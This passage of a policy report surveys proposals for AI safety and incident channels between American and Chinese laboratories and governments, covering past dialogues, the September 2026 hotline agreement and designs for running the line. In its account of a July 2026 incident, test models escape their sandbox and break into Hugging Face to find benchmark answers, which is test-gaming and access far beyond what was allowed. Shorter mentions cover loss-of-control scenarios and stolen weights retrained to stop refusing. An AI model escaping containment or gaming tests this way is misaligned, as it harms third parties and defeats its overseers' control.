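# Proposals for direct safety channels between American and Chinese AI laboratories

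## What is a safety channel between rival AI laboratories, and why do people propose one?

A safety channel is a standing arrangement for AI laboratories to share information about dangers, such as a model that has escaped its test environment or a trick that defeats a model's safeguards. Most proposals concern laboratories in the United States and China, which together build nearly all frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time). The laboratories compete hard, and both governments treat the competition as a matter of national security. People propose a channel anyway because an accident or misuse involving a model in one country can cause damage in the other, and because the engineers who run the model will usually be the first to understand the problem, while diplomats will hear of it later and second-hand.

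Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this mismatch an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier risks, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage a national crisis. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026), neither government yet has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. In September 2026 the two governments pledged further talks on AI safety, and Washington proposed a system for the two to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. But Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list private-sector involvement among the things missing from the proposal.

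### The accident at Hugging Face

Much of the recent argument goes back to a July 2026 accident involving two American companies. OpenAI was testing models on a cybersecurity benchmark, with their usual refusals to help with hacking reduced. The models found a weakness in the sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and escaped. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts a large open repository of models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not yet released; Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two openings in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline, and the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

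Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent was attacking it, but not whose agent it was. Fortune (2026) reported that the company contained the intrusion and went to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own tests. A place to send a description of the attack might have prevented this delay, if every large laboratory had been willing to check the description against its own logs. A phone number for OpenAI would not have been enough, because Hugging Face had no particular reason to call OpenAI, and OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

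Both companies in this incident were in the same country. The same few days of ignorance would be more dangerous with a Chinese company in Hugging Face's position. Xiao warns that distrustful governments may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an intentional attack, so an accident could set off retaliation.

A Chinese model helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their guardrails blocked the work because the providers could not distinguish someone launching an attack from someone responding to one. It then turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) takes this as evidence against treating every Chinese model as purely a security loss for the United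 States, which seems right. Xiao goes further and takes it to show the importance of international cooperation. That stretches the case a little, because anyone can download GLM 5.2 and use it without Z.ai's help.

### What a channel would carry

The most urgent messages would be warnings, so a laboratory needs an emergency point of contact, a named person or desk that outsiders can reach at any hour and that has the authority to respond. A useful warning would cover what the AI system is doing, which networks it has reached, and how to stop it.

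Other information can wait a few days. A laboratory might report an AI incident after the fact, meaning an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. It might also notify others of a model vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make a model misbehave or defeat its safeguards. Security researchers already have a custom for such notices, called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it and keeps it from the public for an agreed period. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also share near misses and defensive lessons, arguing that each now learns them in isolation. It ranks this work second in importance on its agenda and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

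Some proposals also include testing models. Two laboratories might run an agreed exercise together, or each might test the other's model for dangerous behaviour. This is hard to arrange even between laboratories in the same country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models.

A channel might also run through a third party. A clearinghouse would receive a report, check it, remove the names and pass it on. This could suit laboratories that cannot be seen talking to each other. *AI Security Priorities* cites the Information Sharing and Analysis Center as a model. Other high-risk industries use dedicated bodies of this kind to pool reports of threats.

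Rival laboratories can run a channel without liking one another when they face a common threat. According to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to detect when Chinese competitors train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

### The laboratories on each side

The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mostly sell access to closed models. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer keeps the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. The best-known Chinese laboratories are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Their leading models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them.

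Chinese models are some months behind American ones. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the government, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The gap in hacking ability may be larger than the gap in overall scores. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the most recent models that are strong in that field. But the British institute's estimate of the lag for open models in general has shrunk, from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven, according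 to The Decoder. The Chinese laboratories' main handicap is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Because of this lag, an American laboratory will usually encounter a new dangerous ability a few months before a Chinese one, so most early warnings would probably go from America to China. But Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks future breakthroughs in testing and safety may just as well come from Chinese researchers.

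Whether a model's weights are open matters at least as much as the lag. When someone reports a flaw in a closed model, the developer can change the model on its own servers, suspend accounts, or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model can fix the next version but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines. According to The Decoder, Britain's institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models with growing cyber skills. A notice to a Chinese laboratory is therefore most useful before it releases an open-weight model, which is also when the laboratory has the most reason to keep quiet about the model.

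American and Chinese researchers also have unequal access to each other's models. American testers can download a Chinese model and examine it without asking permission. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. The Chinese authorities have not approved any American model for use there, although Tech Policy Press describes Chinese researchers reaching American models through overseas proxies.

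Chinese companies also work under closer state direction. Sheehan describes a system of mandatory registration and testing of models, which began as a way to control online information and now also covers companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents. The state can also intervene in dealings with particular foreign companies. Xiao recounts that Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in the model. A Chinese laboratory is therefore unlikely to run a private channel to an American competitor without official consent.

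American laboratories also have ties to government, including agreements under which CAISI evaluates models before release, but these are looser than the ties Chinese laboratories have. Lim and Kok report that on September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation and said the Chinese government probably knew about them. China called the charge groundless.

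### The dangers both sides share

A channel only makes sense for events that neither side wants. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh recommend a channel between the two governments, limited to sudden events that endanger life or property and require an urgent, large-scale response. They leave hostile acts by a state to other mechanisms, and slow deterioration in a model's performance to ordinary maintenance.

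Agreement looks easiest on preventing misuse by non-state actors. A terrorist group or criminal gang could use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the harm to victims would be the same whichever country the model came from. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have already found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades, and expects Chinese models to do the same soon.

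Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot easily stop or correct it. The Hugging Face intrusion was a mild case because the victim contained it. In June 2024, Lawfare published a more severe scenario to argue for a government hotline. In it, a laboratory in a third country has trained a system that begins to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and seek access to critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing may have only minutes to act together.

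Theft of model weights is a danger mainly for closed models, because anyone can already download the weights of open ones. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's oversight and train it to stop refusing requests. Karson and Koh give the example of non-state actors stealing weights that then spread across global networks. The first theft would most likely be from an American laboratory, but China would have as much reason as anyone to want to know about it.

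Laboratories in both countries can also be exposed to the same software flaws, because they rely on many of the same open-source tools and publish models on the same platforms, especially Hugging Face. Vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's data pipeline affected one company in July 2026, but a similar flaw in a widely used tool would expose everyone who runs it. Whoever found the flaw first would have to decide whom to tell.

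Accidents of any of these kinds can look like attacks. A guilty party would also claim that the incident was not deliberate, so a message denying intent has to include technical detail that the receiver can check. Sheehan makes the related point that talks in general cannot establish the other side's good intentions, but often show whether it has thought seriously about a risk.

### How a channel differs from talks, treaties and pauses

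Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, such as the AI dialogue that the American and Chinese governments held in May 2024. Track II talks are informal and between private experts. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "track 1.5" for unofficial talks that include some government officials. Contact between companies is closest to Track II but fits it poorly, because experts at a Track II meeting exchange views without committing anyone to act, while an engineer at an emergency desk must be able to halt a test or cut off a customer.

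Unlike a treaty, a safety channel need not bind its parties. Karson and Koh want their line to be "communication-only and voluntary", and Sheehan treats binding agreements between the two countries as a bonus. A channel can also be a step towards a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places secure communication between American and Chinese officials at the second stage of a plan whose fourth stage is a formal agreement. But a channel is useful even if no treaty follows. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, argues that the two countries can report incidents and test models together without shared laws or aligned regulation.

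A pause agreement requires much more of laboratories than sharing a warning does, because a laboratory that slows down loses ground to any rival that does not. Fortune reported that laboratories want government-backed rules for this reason, with some way to verify that everyone is slowing down. A warning needs neither, since the recipient can check its own systems and loses little time if the warning was wrong.

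Joint research differs from a safety channel in that it creates new knowledge instead of passing on what one side already knows, and this matters for secrecy. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work on tests for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons skills involves sensitive information that could leak to the partner. Testing each other's models is a borderline case between the two, and Singer would exclude from any exchange the methods for prompting models into disclosing sensitive data.

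### Who wants what

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) favours direct contact between companies. It suggests that international industry consortia admit Chinese companies to their existing dialogues or open a separate track with them. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman has asked for fast, shared incident reporting and Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a global alert system. But they made these requests to the UN Security Council, and Amodei's plan relies on governments.

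Others want governments to run the channel. Karson and Koh would pair the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator. Xiao emphasizes expertise outside government but would also begin with contact points between agencies.

Support for an intermediary is more scattered. It includes OpenAI's idea of linking national AI safety institutes, described in Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*, and the work of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Focal News' *Chinese AI Safety Delegation Briefs OpenAI Staff in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Concordia AI briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October 2026.

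Some Americans oppose exchange because they fear it will spread dangerous know-how. Others, as Guest and Williams noted, resent making concessions to China just to get a meeting. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that there are also Chinese opponents, who believe Washington seeks guardrails whenever its technological lead is thin.

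## What contact have American and Chinese laboratories had so far?

American laboratories have talked with Chinese experts on and off since 2023, but nobody has reported a safety channel between an American laboratory and a Chinese one. At most of the meetings, an academic, a former official or an intermediary took part instead of a Chinese laboratory. Companies from both countries have also signed some of the same documents, apparently without arranging how to contact each other afterwards.

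### The Geneva talks of 2023

The best-known contact took place in Geneva in July and October 2023, and the Financial Times made it public the following January. Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University in Beijing and other institutions backed by the Chinese state. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024), which relays the newspaper's account, reports that three of China's biggest technology companies, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, did not take part. Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend.

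So the American laboratories represented themselves, while academics and state-backed experts represented China. Tsinghua has ties to industry (Zhipu began as a spin-off from the university), but a professor there cannot halt a company's test or search its logs. If an OpenAI model had broken into Alibaba's servers in November 2023, the people OpenAI had met in Geneva could at best have known whom to call. It is unclear why the big Chinese companies did not attend; they may have declined, or the organisers may never have invited them.

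The organiser was the Shaikh Group, a private mediation body that works mainly on the Middle East and North Africa. *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (Cohen, 2024) quotes its founder, Salman Shaikh, as saying the purpose was to underscore the "vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of deploying AI models widely around the world. That broad aim is reasonable for people who have never met, but it has little to do with handling emergencies.

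Accounts differ on how involved governments were. Firstpost writes that the talks had the support of the White House and of British and Chinese officials. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reports that the organisers briefed those officials beforehand, and Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the three governments knew of the meeting in advance. These accounts all seem to rely on one unnamed negotiator who attended. The safer reading is that the governments knew of the meeting in advance, which doesn't mean they endorsed it. The Chinese embassy in London said only that China supports efforts to discuss AI governance and to develop norms by broad consensus.

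Only the outline of the discussion is public. Participants discussed AI's risks, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, and increased funding for safety research. They also looked for areas of technical cooperation and worked on policy proposals. Firstpost and Cohen both report that this work influenced discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November. By contrast, Asia Business Daily reports that the Geneva participants exchanged views on proposals from those two meetings. It is hard to say how much influence there was in either direction because no agenda, participant list or joint text has been published.

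One attendee told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards on AI safety without agreement among this group, and that others would follow more easily once the group agreed. This is a good argument for the talks. But people can agree on a standard in two or three meetings a year without speaking in between, and that arrangement would not help a company whose model has just escaped.

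The negotiator also described plans for more talks, on scientific and technical proposals for aligning AI systems with each society's laws and norms. No later round has been publicly reported. That is weak evidence that none took place, because the press did not report the first meeting for about six months, and the three companies and Tsinghua all declined to comment when it did.

### Meetings of scientists and former officials

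Scientists have met more regularly and more openly than companies have. The main series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the Safe AI Forum convenes. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts five sessions in all.

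The signatories named in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* are mostly academics. They include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Academics can sign statements that a company's lawyers would reject. In Beijing, the signatories agreed on red lines for AI development, ruling out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

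The Venice statement of September 2024 comes closest to the subject of safety channels. In the version printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists want experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans, and would require developers to demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, classes the statement as applying primarily to governments. Under this plan, each laboratory would answer to its own government, and the authorities would coordinate across the border.

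The scientists' meetings may have had their largest effect inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that their cause gained legitimacy when senior Chinese figures joined international events and statements, including Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Safety became a possible policy priority, though still well behind economic growth. If that is right, the meetings helped change Chinese officials' priorities, which the Geneva talks have not been shown to do. But this took years, and a change in officials' priorities is weak evidence about whether two companies could exchange a warning.

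There are many other unofficial dialogues. Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. The participants are often close to government. In May 2024, while officials of the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

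The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. The dialogue produced a glossary with parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. China Focus calls this a modest contribution of a kind that survives political disruption, because it serves both sides' needs at home. The glossary could also help engineers using a future channel avoid misreading terms such as "autonomous" in a warning.

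R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. Deniability is useful in a discussion but would be a serious defect in an emergency line, because whoever receives a warning has to know that the company stands behind it. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that progress over seven years of talks has been very uneven, with sudden advances after some meetings that seemed to go nowhere. A think tank can tolerate this more easily than a company that has to justify its staff's time.

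People from industry have taken part in one long-running Track II dialogue on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records its eighth round, which the committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund held in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics, think-tank experts and people from industry spent four days discussing semiconductors, AI and mobile networks off the record, and produced written recommendations. The proposals they discussed on communication were for more contact between governments, and the listed topics do not include a direct channel between companies.

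### Companies that signed the same documents

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI did not. Each signatory promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below thresholds set in advance. Zhipu made these commitments in its own name, and the text is still available, so anyone can hold the company to it.

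The signatories also promised to "work toward information sharing". This is the closest that laboratories from both countries have come to signing a promise of a safety channel, but the clause specifies no recipient or deadline. A company could keep the promise by sharing information only with its own government.

The Seoul promises also created no new obligations between companies such as Zhipu and OpenAI, because each company made its promises separately. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that Chinese and Western companies were making increasingly similar promises, and saw an upcoming summit as a chance for them to agree on safety and security measures. Similar promises would make such an agreement easier to write, since neither side would have to give up much, but they would not replace it.

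American and Chinese companies went further in September 2024 by working together on security standards for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based body founded in 2023 under a UN framework, announced the collaboration. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* lists Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu as the Chinese participants and Microsoft, Google and Meta as the American ones. The standards were meant to reduce risks along the AI supply chain, such as data leaks and tampering with models.

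Tencent and Baidu, both absent from Geneva a year earlier, worked on this standard, so large Chinese companies evidently will work with American ones under some conditions. Conditions were favourable here because a body with a UN connection hosted the work, and discussing how a company protects its own systems reveals little about how good its models are. A direct channel might do well to start with similar material. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did not take part, and a standard describes general good practice, so companies can't use it to alert each other to a new incident. Nobody has said whether the engineers who worked on it kept each other's contact details, which might be worth more than the document.

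### Concordia AI's visit to OpenAI

The most recent contact came in October 2026 through a go-between, Concordia AI, whose delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI on China's approach to AI safety. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, according to a Politico report of 18 November relayed by Maxwell (2026) in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*.

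Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, and Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees its international work, said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and the possibility of a coordinated slowdown in building more powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers take the risks.

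Concordia AI is poorly placed to answer either question, since only the Chinese leadership can say whether China would slow down, and engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI know better than any visitor what their colleagues worry about. The Americans may have asked out of courtesy, or to compare the answers with what they had heard elsewhere, but more likely they had few Chinese counterparts to ask directly. They were also more interested in intentions, which matter for a pause, than in how to pass on a warning. Maxwell mentions no agreement, follow-up meeting or named contact arising from the visit.

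Google DeepMind did not take part in the Geneva talks but has since joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted. Anthropic did not respond to requests for comment, so it is unclear whether it has had similar contact since 2023. American companies have some reason to be discreet. The visit became public while the Trump administration was considering whether to make firms disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into that use.

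Besides making visits, Concordia AI publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, which came out roughly every two weeks in the autumn of 2026. Its topics included Moonshot AI's steps to curb offensive hacking by Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance, the staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The group also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models and publishes the results. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

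Much of this is what one laboratory's safety team might want to know about another's, and anyone can subscribe to the newsletter. A channel between companies would therefore add least for routine information that both sides are happy to publish, and most where a newsletter cannot help, because the information is urgent or publishing it would help attackers.

American go-betweens have also visited China. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published *Ahead of Beijing*, sent a delegation to Shanghai and Beijing for six days in April 2026, shortly before a summit between the two presidents. The delegation went to find out whether there was a basis for structured dialogue and concluded that there was. It is unclear whether think tanks and groups like Concordia AI could also carry confidential reports between companies, which would require much more of them than arranging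 conversations.

### What a working channel looks like

American laboratories have already set up a channel among themselves. In 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the first three now use it to share information on distillation, as a defense against copying by Chinese laboratories. Although the companies are rivals, they have a standing body with known members and a specific kind of information to share through it. No contact between American and Chinese laboratories has had all of these. The Seoul commitments had members but no body to pass information between them, and the Geneva talks, as far as is known, had neither a standing body nor a Chinese company.

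American executives have not visibly pushed for a direct line either. Altman and Amodei took their requests to governments at the UN Security Council. According to Roytburg, Amodei wanted countries to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then set up a global alert system. That order makes sense for a treaty, but warnings don't need a verification regime, so it seems the alert system should come first.

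Chinese laboratories may lack their government's permission to engage with American ones. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they bring Beijing's buy-in, a "green light from the top" for engagement. He was speaking of dialogue between the two countries in general, but the record of company contact fits his argument fairly well. State-backed institutions came to Geneva with the Chinese government's knowledge, and Tencent and Baidu joined the standards work under a body with UN links. No one has reported a Chinese laboratory approaching an American competitor about safety on its own initiative. If Chan is right, the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could do more to get Chinese companies talking than another round of private talks would.

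## What have the two governments agreed, and does it leave room for a company channel?

When Washington and Beijing announced their agreement of September 2026, each government devoted one sentence to the channel for AI incidents. Neither sentence mentions companies or the agencies that would run the channel. The agreement neither rules out nor authorises direct contact between laboratories. The lack of authorisation matters more in China, where a company would want permission first.

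### The official record, 2024 to 2026

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a fairly positive meeting that produced no joint statement or project. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese about American restrictions on chips.

Accounts differ on whether the American delegates were technical experts. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society faults both sides for sending generalists. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Both held technology policy posts, so they may have seemed like experts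 compared with Chinese diplomats but generalists compared with people who test AI models.

Later in 2024 the two sides agreed to a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The talks did not take place before the Biden administration ended. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It is a statement of principle, and neither side has to communicate with the other to keep it.

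AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no matching announcement at the time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and expected talks within four to eight weeks. Trump sounded less keen, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to propose guardrails while the two countries were competing.

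The talks took four months to arrange. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead trade negotiator, met in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of the trade consultations. On 21 September, ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that Bessent had told CNBC the two sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line" when an AI safety incident occurs.

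The White House published the agreement in a fact sheet on 25 September, and China's State Council followed a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. In the American version, the two countries have "established" the dialogue and will hold the next exchange "by November". In the Chinese version, they agree to establish it and will hold the exchange "in November". The Americans also wrote "super intelligence", or SI, where the Chinese wrote "AI".

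Only the last of these differences seems likely to cause trouble. Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text suggests otherwise. Most specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a duty officer in Beijing could reasonably wonder whether an "SI incident" includes a hijacked chatbot.

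In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

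Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether a separate session of the AI dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Bessent's summary the next day, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also omits both. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

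Bessent did report from Shenzhen that the two sides had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's account includes only Xi's general call for human control, so for now the evidence for the military pledge is Bessent's description. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

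The AI talks have continued despite disputes over technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, but Xi still called for coordination on safety. This is mildly encouraging, because a channel that depends on good relations would be of little use.

### What the agreement leaves undefined

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear what would trigger an alert. An escaped agent that its developer catches within an hour might or might not count as a serious incident, and the same is true of stolen weights that nobody has yet used.

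Chinese negotiators apparently know about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the talks on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary's own list of specifics covers which incidents a side must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what should happen if it fails to report. It also says the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.

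Penalties for failing to report would be the hardest item to agree on. According to EconoTimes, Bessent thinks either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, which sounds optional. One argument for a duty to report is that governments like to keep embarrassing accidents quiet. But a government often couldn't tell when the other had withheld something, and officials could end up arguing about late messages instead of reading them. An optional line would be easier to start, and the two sides could add duties once they had used it for a while.

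Neither text gives a response time. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so two desks keeping normal office hours would never be open at the same time. The channel needs night staff in both capitals who know which officials to call.

The two sides may also disagree about who else should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wants AI governance to give more countries a voice. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two governments could set up an alert line between themselves before settling this, as long as neither insists on dealing with both questions together.

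### A proposal for running the line

The most developed public plan comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh published its provisional recommendations between the Beijing summit and the September agreement. They argue that existing lines are too slow and that their operators lack the expertise to judge an AI incident. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, for example, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Chinese officials have also left calls on older hotlines unanswered during political crises.

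Elmgren and Koh would limit membership to the two countries, since every extra party brings its own agenda and makes coordination harder. Civilian agencies would run the line because political shocks tend to disrupt military contacts. Operators would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the line working. Both governments would formally recognise the arrangement and provide for its renewal, which might keep it from lapsing when the American presidency changes hands, as the Geneva dialogue did. Messages would contain technical facts about an incident, but no accusations or intelligence.

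A common American objection is that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh reply that Beijing has no reason to do so if it wants the line as much as Washington does. They cite China's 2025 emergency response plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as evidence of its interest. The plan shows concern about accidents at home, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing wants to hear about them from Americans. The September agreement is better evidence, though outsiders don't know what either side gave up to get it.

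The plan has three tiers, which determine when officials use the line and how it works in each case. The tiers build on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. If the tiers follow the same order, officials would use the line routinely to share general lessons, more urgently to notify each other of an incident, and most urgently while both sides were trying to contain one.

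Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty. They differ here from Yuyuan Tantian, which wants penalties.

A companion proposal from the institute would support the line with a regular dialogue. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, models this dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Participants would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of officials and industry representatives. This is the clearest opening for laboratories in any of the government proposals, though it could include them in meetings without giving them a phone line.

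### Which agencies could run it

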